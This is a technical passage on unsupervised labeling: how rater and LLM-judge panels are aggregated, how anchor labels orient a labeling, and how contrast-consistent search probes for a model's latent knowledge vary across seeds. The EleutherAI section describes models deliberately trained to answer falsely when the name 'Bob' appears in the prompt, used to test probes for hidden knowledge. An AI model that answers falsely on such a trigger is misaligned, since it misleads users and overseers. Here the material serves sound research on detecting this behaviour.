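A Bayesian designer can express the same assumption as a preference in the prior. Suppose the prior probability of a rater's accuracy is proportional to that accuracy, so that 80% is four times as probable as 20%. The prior then favours accuracies of 80, 70 and 60% over their mirror image of 20, 30 and 40% by 4 × 7/3 × 3/2 = 14 to 1. Because both solutions fit the reports equally well, the odds stay at about 14 to 1 however many items the raters label. The sampler would still spend about a fifteenth of its time in the mirror image, which fits Jasra and colleagues' warning that label switching can occur under informative priors too.

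Adding raters changes the odds much more than adding items. With ten raters who are right 70% of the time, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 in favor of the right naming of the classes. If the raters are right only 30% of the time, the odds are just as high for the wrong naming. Rerunning the analysis with a weaker prior shows how much of the confidence came from the prior, but not whether the prior was right.

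Knowing what share of the items belongs to each class can settle which class is which, without any assumption about accuracy. Suppose that 10% of proposed plans are dangerous and that rater 1 is right 80% of the time on both kinds of plan. She calls 26% of the plans dangerous. With "dangerous" coded as +1 and "safe" as −1, her average vote is −0.48 and the average truth is −0.8. Dividing the first by the second gives her scaled accuracy, +0.6. Fu and colleagues warn that this division is very inaccurate when the classes are nearly equal. It also fails for raters who lean toward one answer. A rater who calls 26% of the plans dangerous without reading them gets the same 0.6, although her near-zero scaled agreement with the other raters would show that something is wrong.

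### Errors that raters share

These models can fail when raters share a misconception, even if every rater is better than chance. Suppose that five raters are each right on 80% of questions and all wrongly believe that a virus causes cholera. The model multiplies their odds as if they were independent and puts the odds that they are right at 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1. If they all learned it from the same source, their five votes provide no more evidence than one.

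Raters who copy each other also get inflated accuracy estimates. Suppose two raters always give identical answers and are right 45% of the time, while a third, independent rater is right 80% of the time. The copies have a scaled agreement of 1 with each other and −0.06 with the third rater. The triplet formula therefore gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the third rater 47%. The true average accuracy is 57%, so the better-than-chance assumption holds, but the program adopts the copies' answers and is wrong on 55% of the items.

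Detecting this takes at least four raters, because with three raters there are three equations in three unknowns, which usually have an exact solution. Suppose the fourth rater is independent and right 70% of the time. The triplet of one copy and the two independent raters then gives the copy an estimated accuracy of 45%, while any triplet with both copies gives it 100%. Such a large gap shows that some raters' errors are related. It can't show whether the class names are reversed, because reversing them leaves every scaled agreement unchanged.

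A designer who knows which raters are copies can include that in the model. Fu and colleagues' method accepts a map of the dependencies between sources, and its basic form needs three groups that are independent of one another. This doesn't help if the whole panel shares a belief. The method fits a hidden class to explain the raters' agreement, so if common opinion explains that agreement better than truth does, the classes will represent common opinion.

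### Panels of language models

Researchers increasingly use these methods to combine the judgments of several language models, which share much of their training data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Of the models that got a question wrong, 87% on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The paper concludes that no unsupervised rule can recover this knowledge, but the failure of one voting rule is not enough to support that claim.

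Asking one model repeatedly is worse than asking different models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that repeated samples from one model are nearly clones, though the errors of different models are also substantially correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 52,500 judgments from seven models showed strong correlation between repeated answers about the same item, in every model and with every prompt. A Dawid-Skene-style statistical model that ignored this correlation was biased and overconfident; the paper's alternative accounts for it.

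Estimated weights may also add nothing when the judges are alike. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) used leading language models as judges of debate replies, and their scores correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.91 on three of the criteria. A label model that assumed independence ranked the debate systems exactly as the plain average did on all four criteria. Adding smaller judges, whose correlation with the leading ones was only 0.17 to 0.27, changed the rankings more. But low correlation can come from noise as well as from independent insight, so a changed ranking isn't necessarily a better one.

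Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use comparisons between pairs of replies to estimate the quality of the competing models and the reliability of the judges together. The reliability parameter multiplies the gap in quality between two models, so reversing the sign of every judge's reliability and every model's quality leaves the predictions unchanged. As with any other set of comparisons, the reversed ranking fits equally well, and the designer has to assume that judges generally prefer better replies. Xu and colleagues found that their rankings matched human preferences better than rankings that treat all judges equally. They also warn that if the model of the judges is wrong, more data can increase confidence in a wrong result.

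Other work models the dependence directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that assuming independence is suboptimal when a hidden factor unrelated to the right answer influences all the judges. Such a model can correct the overconfidence, but it still has to identify which hidden factor is the truth. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which estimates judges' reliability without labels, cautions that better agreement doesn't mean shared biases are gone. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) instead calibrates the judges with a limited number of known answers, which can expose an error the whole panel shares.

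## Orienting a labeling with a few known answers

Assumptions about raters or class sizes can lead a designer to name the classes wrongly, and the data may not show the error. Looking up a few correct answers avoids these assumptions. An *anchor label* is a known correct answer used to decide which class of a finished labeling means "true". One was enough for the ten questions about strawberries and the Titanic because the two groups matched the truth perfectly. Real labelings contain mistakes, so an anchor may fall on a mislabeled question.

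### A vote among anchors

Suppose a labeling has two classes, and the better of its two namings is right on a share a of the items. The designer picks k items at random, looks up their answers and keeps the naming that matches more of them. Each anchor favours the better naming with probability a, so for an odd number of anchors the chance of choosing the wrong naming is

Σ C(k, j) · aʲ · (1 − a)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to (k − 1)/2

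where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of k. An even number of anchors does no better than the odd number just below it, because of ties. The table gives the chance of choosing wrongly.

| Accuracy of the better naming | 1 anchor | 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | Anchors for a 5% risk | Anchors by Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% | 41% | 37% | 31% | about 270 | 600 |
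| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 15% | 67 | 150 |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% | 2% | 15 | 38 |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% | under 0.1% | 7 | 17 |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3 | 10 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1 | 8 |

The last column uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, which puts a simple upper limit on the risk:

e^(−2k(a − ½)²)

The limit is loose. For 11 anchors and a = 0.7 it is 41%, although the true risk is 8%. It does show that halving the distance between a and one half quadruples the number of anchors needed.

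Choosing the wrong orientation is more likely when the labeling is less accurate, but it also lowers accuracy by less. With five anchors, the average loss is largest, at 7 points, for labelings that are about 65% right.

The designer can use fewer anchors on average by looking them up one at a time and stopping when one naming leads by three. For a = 0.7, this takes 6.4 anchors on average and picks the wrong naming 7% of the time, about as often as a fixed vote of 11. Stopping early works because the odds depend only on the lead. If the two namings are equally likely beforehand, a lead of d makes the leading one (a/(1 − a))ᵈ times as likely as the other, whether the count is 3 to 0 or 13 to 10.

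### What a label is worth compared with unlabeled data

In the 1990s Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover compared the value of labeled and unlabeled examples. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) describes the assumptions of their 1995 paper. There are two classes, and the learner knows exactly how the measurements are distributed within each class and how common each class is, but not which distribution belongs to which class.

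Without any labels, the learner can do no better than toss a coin for the naming, so the average error is one half however much unlabeled data there is. Let R be the lowest error that any classifier could reach. The first label leads to the wrong naming with probability R, which makes the average error

(1 − R)·R + R·(1 − R) = 2R(1 − R)

or 42% when R is 30%. As the number of labels grows, the error approaches R exponentially fast, according to the summary in *On semi-supervised learning* (2018).

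Castelli and Cover (1996) assumed that the class shares were also unknown, so the learner had to estimate them from unlabeled data. One important result, as summarized in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples When the Model Is Imperfect*, is that labeled data is "exponentially more valuable than unlabeled data" in certain regimes.

Unlabeled data improve the partition, and labels name its classes. Dan and colleagues show that for well-behaved families of distributions, the extra error due to an imperfect partition shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of unlabeled examples, so halving that error takes four times as many examples. For a labeling with a = 0.7, eight more anchors always at least halve the risk of a wrong naming. Once the naming is right, more anchors used only for naming don't help, but more unlabeled data can still improve the partition.

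The result also depends on each class forming one clean component of the data, and *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* says this is unlikely in most realistic situations. Dan and colleagues therefore allow the learned classes to differ from the true ones. Their upper bound on the final error includes a term for this mismatch, which neither more labels nor more unlabeled data can reduce.

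Weighting each anchor by how well it fits each class improves on the plain vote, because an anchor deep inside one class is better evidence of which class is which than an anchor near the boundary. When two bell-shaped classes overlap heavily, the plain vote needs about four times as many labels as the weighted one. If a probe gives an item a probability p for its class, the item's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). This requires trustworthy probabilities, which CCS probes often don't give.

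### Naming more than two classes

With K classes, the designer has to match K clusters to K names. The obvious method is to give each cluster the most common answer among its anchors. Suppose twelve anchors fall into three clusters of photographs like this:

| | Truck | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The obvious method names two clusters "truck" and none "car". If each name must go to exactly one cluster, the best match is truck, car and bus, which agrees with eight of the twelve anchors. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best match without trying all K! possibilities, in time that grows as K³. Dan and colleagues use it with the weighted fits instead of plain counts.

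Some classes may not appear among the anchors. If the clusters are pure and equally large, the average number of random draws needed to see every class is K(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/K), which is about 29 for ten classes and 519 for a hundred. This is the *coupon collector's problem*. The designer can stop once only one class is missing, since its name goes to the one unnamed cluster. This reduces the average by K draws, leaving a single anchor for two classes. Dan and colleagues prove that a number of labels proportional to K log K is still enough when the classes overlap and the learned clusters are only roughly right, provided the correct matching fits clearly better than any other.

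Their experiments measured how often the matching was right with 3 to 99 labels, in steps of 3, over 50 repetitions. The Hungarian method needed fewer than 20 labels to be nearly always right on simulated data, and fewer than 40 on MNIST's handwritten digits. It did worse with 16 classes, but it was the only method to get more than half of those matchings right. Each cluster in the MNIST test was a model of a single digit, so the experiment tested only the naming of clusters, not the clustering itself.

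Rare classes require many random anchors. If a class makes up 1% of the items, 100 random anchors miss it 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires 299. When the designer can choose which answers to look up, it is better to take items from each cluster. If the clusters are pure, this needs only K − 1 answers.

If there are more clusters than classes, several clusters can share a name, so names can't be worked out by elimination. Asano and colleagues used 128 clusters for ten classes. Naming them all would take 128 known answers if one is chosen from each cluster, or about 700 on average if the answers are picked at random.

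### Labelings made of separate parts

A two-class labeling can also need several anchors if flipping part of it leaves the objective unchanged. Suppose a dataset covers ten topics, and the model's predictions link the labels within each topic but not between topics. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to orient the labeling, so orienting it correctly takes ten bits of information instead of one.

Ten anchors are plenty if the whole labeling shares one orientation. If the labeling is 90% right when correctly oriented, a vote among the ten anchors picks the wrong orientation about 0.1% of the time. If the labeling instead covers ten topics that each need their own orientation, with one anchor per topic, each anchor picks the wrong orientation 10% of the time. Average accuracy then falls from 90% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

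Rigollet, in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, studies this kind of vote. The data form dense clusters with sparse regions between them, and the method gives each cluster the majority label of the known answers that fall inside it. If the clusters are known exactly, the error exceeds the lowest possible error within them by at most

2 Σ δⱼ e^(−nδⱼ²/2)

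where n is the number of labeled examples. Here δⱼ measures how much cluster j matters. It is the share of all items that lie in the cluster and have its majority label, minus the share that lie there and have the other label. Small or mixed clusters have a small δⱼ, so they need many labels, but naming one of them wrongly also adds little to the total error. Rigollet notes that unlabeled data don't help with items that lie outside the dense regions, which need ordinary training on labels.

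With the CCS loss, every question would need its own anchor if the probe didn't use one direction for all of them. The designer can check how consistently that direction works across topics by taking several anchors from each topic and seeing whether the majority of anchors in each topic support the same naming.

### Which answers to look up

The figures in the first table assume that the anchors are a random sample of the items to be labeled. In practice, people choose items whose answers are easy to find. The labeling may be most accurate on these items, so fewer anchors are needed, but they can also mislead.

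Suppose a probe has learned to recognize claims that sound plausible. On easy questions the plausible answer is usually true, so labeling the plausible claims "true" is right 95% of the time. On trick questions the plausible answer is usually false, so the same naming is right 35% of the time and the opposite naming would be right 65% of the time. A designer who uses eleven easy anchors will almost certainly choose the first naming, and looking up more easy answers will only make the designer surer of it.

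No single choice of which label means "true" is right for both the easy and the hard questions, so this is another labeling whose parts must be oriented separately. That requires looking up answers to some hard questions as well, although these take the most work to get. Fifteen of them would still leave an 11% chance of orienting the hard questions wrongly.

Anchors from a different dataset carry a similar risk, though there is some evidence that the direction a probe finds carries over between tasks. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on others, a probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They suggest that the difference between correct and incorrect answers is especially pronounced on easy tasks. If so, a designer could orient a probe on reviews, where correct answers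 are easy to get, and use it elsewhere. Canavan and colleagues add labeled easy data to the training objective, which affects how the probe divides the examples as well as which group is called correct.

The person who supplies the answers can also be wrong. If she is right with probability q, and her mistakes are unrelated to those of the labeling, then each of her answers matches the better naming with probability

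aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

For a = 0.7 and a perfect source, 15 anchors keep the risk at 5%. This rises to about 25 anchors if the source is right 90% of the time, and about 420 if it is right 60% of the time, like the annotators who judged blog posts for Wen and colleagues. The source's mistakes must also be unrelated to the probe's. If an annotator and a probe share a misconception, they will agree about it, and their agreement will count as evidence for the naming.

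### Reporting the better of two orientations

Researchers usually have all the answers to a benchmark, and many skip the vote and report the accuracy of the better of the two namings, as Burns and colleagues did for each test set. Canavan and colleagues choose the direction of an unsupervised probe by *AUROC*, the probability that the probe gives a random true item a higher score than a random false one. Reversing a probe turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so choosing the direction this way also takes the better of two scores.

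The shortcut uses labels, although only to settle one bit per test. It therefore overstates the accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing. On n test items, the accuracy of such a probe has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) around one half. On average it misses one half by about 0.8 standard deviations in one direction or the other, and the shortcut always counts the miss as a gain, which comes to

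0.4/√n

This gain is 2 points for the 400 test items that Burns and colleagues used for most datasets, and 2.8 points for the 200 in their smallest. About one chance-level probe in twenty would appear at least 55% accurate on 400 items. For AUROC on a balanced test set, the gain is slightly larger, about 0.46/√n. If a designer orients a labeling with 25 anchors and then estimates its accuracy from the same 25, the gain is 8 points. A chance-level labeling will then look 58% accurate on average, so she should measure accuracy on other items.

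The shortcut can inflate accuracy even when the test set is large enough to make sampling noise negligible. A direction chosen at random may well track something related to the answers, so that its true accuracy is 60% or 40% with equal probability. Its average accuracy is then 50%, but the shortcut gives 60%. A fair comparison gives every method the same advantage, including probes with random weights. Canavan and colleagues did this in one part of their study. They also chose the better direction for supervised probes trained on examples from only one class, to compare them with random probes.

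For a probe that is truly 70% accurate, the shortcut almost never picks the wrong naming on 400 items, so it measures the quality of the partition well, but not the accuracy someone without labels would get. CCS averaged 71.2% in the 2022 experiments, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers, which are already labeled "Yes" and "No". If CCS had been 71.2% accurate on every test and one random anchor had determined each naming, it would have averaged 59%. With 11 anchors for each probe it would have reached 68%, and with 25 about 71%. The advantage over the models' own answers therefore depends on having a dozen or more known answers for each dataset, or a working method for orienting the probe without labels.

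Scoring a probe by the better of its two namings can also hide a labeling whose sides swap meaning between datasets. If a probe is right 30% of the time on a new dataset, the opposite naming is right 70% of the time, so the reported result looks like successful transfer. Burns and colleagues describe this rule as applying to their evaluations in general. Their transfer results therefore show that a direction separates true from false on several datasets, but not necessarily that the same side means "true" on each. Fixing the naming on the first dataset and keeping it for the others would test both the separation and the consistency of the naming.

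### What anchors can't repair

An anchor, meaning a question with a known answer, helps determine which group in a two-class labeling gets which label, but it doesn't move any item from one group to the other. Spot checks on human raters can do more, because raters who expect them may change their reports. If the labeling groups the ten questions by mood rather than by correct answer, the anchors' vote on which group gets which label is no better than chance, however many anchors there are.

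Anchors can at least reveal when a labeling is unrelated to the truth. The chance that one of such a labeling's namings matches nine or more of ten anchors is about 2%. So nine matches are good evidence that the labeling is related to the truth, and six are a warning. The test becomes weaker when the designer tries many labelings. Among 20 unrelated ones, there is a 35% chance that at least one passes.

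Several candidate classifiers may fit all the known answers. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, describes a method by Matti Kääriäinen for choosing among them. The method measures how often each pair disagrees on unlabeled data and chooses the classifier whose largest disagreement with any other is smallest. If A and C disagree on 20% of the items, and B disagrees with each of them on 10%, the method chooses B. Assuming that one of the three is right, B is wrong on at most 10% of the items, while A or C might be wrong on 20%. The survey notes that the guarantee improves by at most a factor of two over choosing without unlabeled data.

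The survey also describes a more general theory by Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum, which covers coherence objectives well. A *compatibility function* scores how well each classifier fits the unlabeled data, for instance by checking that its boundary avoids crowded regions. The designer discards classifiers with poor scores and uses labels to choose among the rest. The fewer classifiers remain, the fewer labels the designer needs, and orientation is the extreme case in which only a labeling and its flip are left. But if the compatibility function doesn't suit the problem, the designer may discard the good classifiers and have only bad ones to choose from.

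The hardest case is a labeling that follows human beliefs, because it matches most of the answers that people can supply. If some of those answers are popular mistakes, it may match them better than a labeling of the truth would. To use a question that people get wrong as an anchor, the designer needs another source for the answer, such as a measurement, a proof or a later event.

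## Repeating the run: seeds, restarts and what their spread reveals

Known answers can show which label in a finished labeling means "true", but a second run of the same program may return a different labeling. A vast number of labelings get a perfect score under contrast-consistent search (CCS), and the one a run reaches depends partly on its random starting point. Repeating the run with new seeds requires no labels, and comparing the results shows how much the labeling depends on chance.

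### How starting weights decide the result

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose only two features differ within the contrast pairs. One tracks the right answer. The other tracks an irrelevant word that someone has added to every question, "banana" for half of them and "shed" for the rest. A probe gives the features weights α and β, and its logit on a "Yes" statement is

αh + βg

where h is 1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and g is 1 or −1 depending on the word. The "No" statement has the opposite logit, so the two outputs always add up to 1 and only the confidence term affects training.

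Let α and β both be positive. On half the questions the features point the same way and the logit has size α + β. On the other half they point in opposite directions and the logit has size |α − β|. The confidence term falls fastest where the probe is least confident, so training mostly widens the gap between the two weights. The larger weight grows, the smaller one shrinks to zero, and the probe ends up sorting by whichever feature started with the larger weight. Since either weight can also be negative, a run can end with the probe tracking the truth, the truth reversed, the word, or the word reversed.

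If the features are equally strong and their starting weights come from the same bell curve, half the seeds lead to the truth feature. If the word shifts the activations twice as far as the truth does, a run ends at the truth only when the truth's starting weight is more than twice the word's, which happens in (2/π)·arctan(½) of runs, or about 30%. Principal component analysis (PCA) would return the stronger feature every time because it has no starting weights. Real probes have thousands of weights and more complicated training rules, so the 30% is only an illustration.

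### Fifty seeds, a banana and a shed

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment on real activations. Their main results come from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained each kind of probe with 50 seeds. They changed the prompts in three ways:

| Change to the prompt | Task | CCS | PCA and k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in "Banana" or "Shed" at random | Movie reviews | Two groups of seeds, one of them 100% accurate on the word | Sort by the word |
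| "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", at random | Movie reviews | Follows Alice, one group | Follow Alice |
| Alice gives wrong answers about companies | Topic of a text | Almost half the seeds follow Alice on companies | Mostly right on companies |

In the first experiment, accuracy on the reviews themselves fell to 50%, so the CCS seeds that missed the word apparently didn't find the sentiment either. On encyclopedia entries, where the task is to name the topic, some CCS seeds found the right topic and others found the word, much as in the two-feature example.

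The second experiment is more realistic, because real text is full of opinions. The prompt describes Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not represent her beliefs, since a probe that checked whether the answer repeats her word would give the same results. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the probes did not track her view when the prompt mentioned it once. With five mentions they also tracked it, though CCS probes trained from different seeds tended to disagree.

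In the third experiment, the prompt never states Alice's opinion about the text in question. It shows her answering earlier examples, where she avoids saying "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Half the texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues oriented each probe using only the non-company texts, since using all the texts could have flipped a probe that followed Alice and hidden what it had learned. The probes that followed her on companies were still accurate on other topics, so they had not simply failed to train. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic, but a plot of the activations showed separate clusters for company texts, which suggests that the rival feature was nearly as prominent. T5-FLAN-XXL showed no such effect.

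Averaging over seeds hides splits like these. If half the seeds are 100% accurate on some property and half are 50% accurate, the mean is 75%, although no run had that accuracy.

Varying only the seed also misses some of the arbitrariness in the results, because every run uses the same prompt. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues compared a plain prompt with two others that a careful user might have written. One asked for literal answers, and the other attributed the same instructions to a professor. Chinchilla's probes did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the other two, and PCA and k-means improved the most.

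### Different directions, similar answers

Two runs can produce different weights and still give nearly the same answers. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) trained a series of CCS probes, each constrained to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On most datasets he found more than 20 probes with accuracy similar to that of the first.

These 20 directions need not be separate sources of evidence about truth. Twenty perpendicular directions can each make the same angle with a single truth direction, with a cosine of 1/√20, or 0.22. Each then picks up 22% of the gap between true and false, which is enough to tell them apart if the activations vary little in other respects along that direction. Roger's own check favours this reading. When he deleted the direction that joins the average true activation to the average false one, both CCS and supervised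 probes fell to chance accuracy.

He also found that untrained probes with random weights reach 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. CCS and supervised probes still do better than a lucky random probe would, but he recommends judging CCS against random probes rather than against 50% accuracy.

Fry and colleagues measured the *cosine similarity* between the directions of 20 CCS probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table shows this similarity alongside accuracy, averaged over five datasets. The last two columns are for PCA and the more accurate version of their loss.

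| Model | Similarity among CCS probes | CCS accuracy | PCA | Their loss, tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 0.84 | 69% | 74% | 74% |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 0.88 | 83% | 75% | 82% |
| DeBERTa | 0.86 | 77% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.53 | 55% | 57% | 59% |

The probes disagree most on GPT-Neo, where they barely beat guessing. But DeBERTa's probes agree with each other almost as closely as any in the table, and they are nine points less accurate than PCA. Agreement among seeds is therefore some evidence that training has found a particular solution, but poor evidence of how accurate that solution is.

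Their loss, called midpoint-displacement, uses u and v, the two logits of a pair, and weights of length 1. It minimizes

λ·(average of (u + v)²) − (1 − λ)·(average of (u − v)²)

Increasing λ puts more weight on consistency and less on a wide gap between the two statements. One value of λ gave directions with a similarity of 0.63 to those of CCS, so the loss is a fair description of the CCS objective. A different value gave the best accuracy.

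### Keeping the lowest loss of ten

Researchers usually respond to this variation by running the program several times and keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did with their ten runs of each probe. This discards runs that got stuck, for example near a loss of 0.20, the lowest a constant output can reach. Restarting also helps when the right labeling has the lowest loss but is hard to reach. If one run in ten finds it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs will.

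Keeping the lowest-loss run can also favor a property other than truth. In the two-feature example with the stronger word, runs that settle on the word tend to reach a lower loss in the same training time, because a stronger feature makes the outputs confident sooner. A single run finds the truth 30% of the time, but the lowest-loss run of ten almost never does. Restarts therefore push CCS toward the most salient property, which PCA would have found without them.

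Loss tracks accuracy when the runs differ mainly in how well they separate true from false. It can't when they separate the questions by different properties, because Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem shows that a probe with the same loss exists for any list of answers. Burns and colleagues also used the loss to choose between a model's encoder and decoder, and chose the encoder for UnifiedQA. The choice made little difference in their tests (82.1% against 81.0%), but in Fry and colleagues' tests the encoder probes were 14 points worse.

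A designer who has a similar dataset with known answers can plot loss against accuracy over many seeds on that dataset before relying on the loss elsewhere. The plot won't show the effect of a rival property that occurs only in the new data.

### Removing the random start

Other researchers have replaced the search with a calculation that gives the same result every time. Several of these methods choose the weights, again of length 1, that maximize the average of

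w(u² + v²) − 2uv

Setting w = 1 gives PCA on the differences, which weights the confidence and consistency parts equally. Setting w = 1 − 2λ gives midpoint-displacement, and w = 0 gives Schouten and Bloem's simpler method. The expression is quadratic in the weights, so the best direction is an *eigenvector* of a matrix computed from the activations, and its *eigenvalue* is the direction's score.

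The choice of w matters when something other than truth varies a lot. Suppose the logits are 1 and −1 along the truth direction, and vary independently with variance 4 along another. With w = 1, the truth direction scores 4 and the other scores 8. With w = 0, the truth direction scores 2 and the other scores 0. High variance along another direction probably explains why PCA failed at the full stop on three of Schouten and Bloem's datasets, where the second or fourth principal component, instead of the first, was between 92% and 97% accurate.

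Schouten and Bloem also tried minimizing a ratio, the average of (u + v)² divided by the average of u² + v². They compared both methods with 30 seeds of CCS on Llama-2-7b. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of their comparisons.

| Dataset and position | CCS: lowest | CCS: median | CCS: highest | w = 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, answer word | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
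| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 | 93 | 94 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer word | 49 | 86 | 90 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer word | 51 | 55 | 68 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, full stop | 45 | 57 | 68 | 58 | 56 |

The calculation matches CCS when its seeds agree and falls between the worst and best runs when they don't, so it improves reliability but not accuracy. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a typical CCS seed beats both methods, but an unlucky one does no better than chance.

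The eigenvalues are the more useful output. If the first is much larger than the rest, one direction stands out as contrast-consistent. If several are nearly equal, several directions are about equally good, and Schouten and Bloem found this flatter pattern on exactly the datasets where CCS was unreliable. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, two directions stood out. The first separated pleasant from unpleasant outcomes, such as guests who were gracious and guests who went hungry. The second identified the right answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS seed. Schouten and Bloem could measure this because they had the answers, but someone without labels would have to choose between the two directions and decide which end of the chosen one means "correct".

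EleutherAI, an AI research group, had started from the same problem, that CCS may need many trials to produce a good probe. Its method, VINC-S (2024), adds two terms to the formula, one that rewards giving paraphrases of a statement the same score and an optional one that uses labeled examples. The best direction is again an eigenvector, so the result no longer depends on the seed. An eigenvector and its negative are equally good, so the group used labels to choose between them.

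The test used models that their trainers had taught to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" does. The group trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. Performance is in AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Method, averaged over all layers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best settings of VINC-S | 0.648 |
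| Difference between the average true and false activations, with labels | 0.630 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 0.611 |

EleutherAI calls the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful". On average across layers, the negation consistency term hurt performance and the variance term helped, the opposite of what the group had expected of the variance term. This seems to conflict with Schouten and Bloem's success at w = 0, which is negation consistency alone. But the two tests were quite different, since Schouten and Bloem tested on the kind of data they trained on, while EleutherAI tested transfer to contexts where the model answers falsely.

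*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) targets the rival features rather than the random start. As Schouten and Bloem describe it, the method groups the activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately, which improved CCS and PCA in various settings. If the clusters follow the added word in the banana prompts, this should prevent a linear probe from answering "Yes" to every banana question, just as ordinary normalization prevents it from answering "Yes" to everything. If the clusters followed the right answers, the method would also remove the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

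A calculation without seeds always returns the same direction for the same data, which a user could mistake for certainty. If the top two eigenvalues are nearly equal, dropping a few questions can change their order. Repeating the calculation on random subsets of the questions serves the same purpose as changing the seed. Burns and colleagues similarly trained CCS on small samples of pairs, 32 times for each sample size. Even a single pair sometimes gave good accuracy, but results on individual datasets varied widely.

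### Comparing the runs

The following procedure works for any objective that a designer can afford to run repeatedly.

1. **Choose the number of seeds from the rarest outcome worth catching.** If a share q of runs ends in some outcome, n runs miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For an outcome that one run in ten produces, ten seeds miss it 35% of the time, 30 seeds 4% and 50 seeds 0.5%. Searches over labels cost far more than probes, so a designer may have to settle for a few, and then can't tell whether a failure like the one Shrivastava and colleagues had with ICM is typical.
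2. **Set aside the empty runs.** Compare each loss with the best constant output, and record the share of "Yes" answers.
3. **Compare answers on the same questions.** For each pair of runs, find the share m on which they agree, and take the larger of m and 1 − m.
4. **Group the runs that agree closely,** and flip runs within each group until they match.
5. **Orient each group separately** with known answers.
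6. **Repeat with other prompts and other samples of the data.**

Suppose four runs label the ten questions about strawberries and the Titanic. Run 1 gives the right answers, and run 2 gives the opposite answers except on question 10. Run 3 labels the questions by mood, and run 4 does the same with the labels reversed. In each cell, the first number counts the answers on which the two runs match, and the second counts the matches after reversing one run's answers if that gives more.

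| | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 → 9 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Run 2 | – | 6 → 6 | 4 → 6 |
| Run 3 | – | – | 0 → 10 |

The raw match counts average 3.5 out of ten and show no clear pattern. After allowing for the flip, the runs form two groups, with nine or ten matches within each group and five or six between them. Averaging all four runs would mix truth with mood, so the designer should keep the groups separate and use the anchors to check which one fits the known answers better.

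With real data, the agreement matrix needs a baseline. Two unrelated labelings of 400 questions, each half "Yes", agree on about 50% of them, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If each is 90% "Yes", they agree on about 82%, so correlation is a better measure than raw agreement when answers are skewed. Untrained probes give a stricter baseline, since the data alone can make them agree. Farquhar and colleagues used a third baseline, which needs labels to measure each method's accuracy. Two methods with accuracies a and b and unrelated errors agree on ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, or 62.5% if both are 75% accurate. CCS and PCA agreed more than this formula predicts in every case.

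If the matrix has no groups and most pairs of probes agree only slightly more than untrained probes do, many directions are usually about equally good. More restarts won't help, and the designer should look for what else differs within the contrast pairs.

A report on such a method should give the lowest, median and highest accuracy over all seeds, and the accuracy of the run the selection rule would have kept. On SNLI, Schouten and Bloem's seeds had a mean accuracy of 71% and a median of 86%, so either figure alone would mislead. The report should also state the size of each group, how the designer oriented the runs, and what random probes score.

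### When every seed agrees

The number of groups is a rough measure of how much outside information the designer still needs. Four groups with two namings each leave eight candidates, so choosing one takes three bits. Burns had hoped that a model would represent few truth-like features, so that a few bits would be enough to pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. Rerunning training with different seeds can't resolve the disagreement, because it finds only the labelings that training happens to reach.

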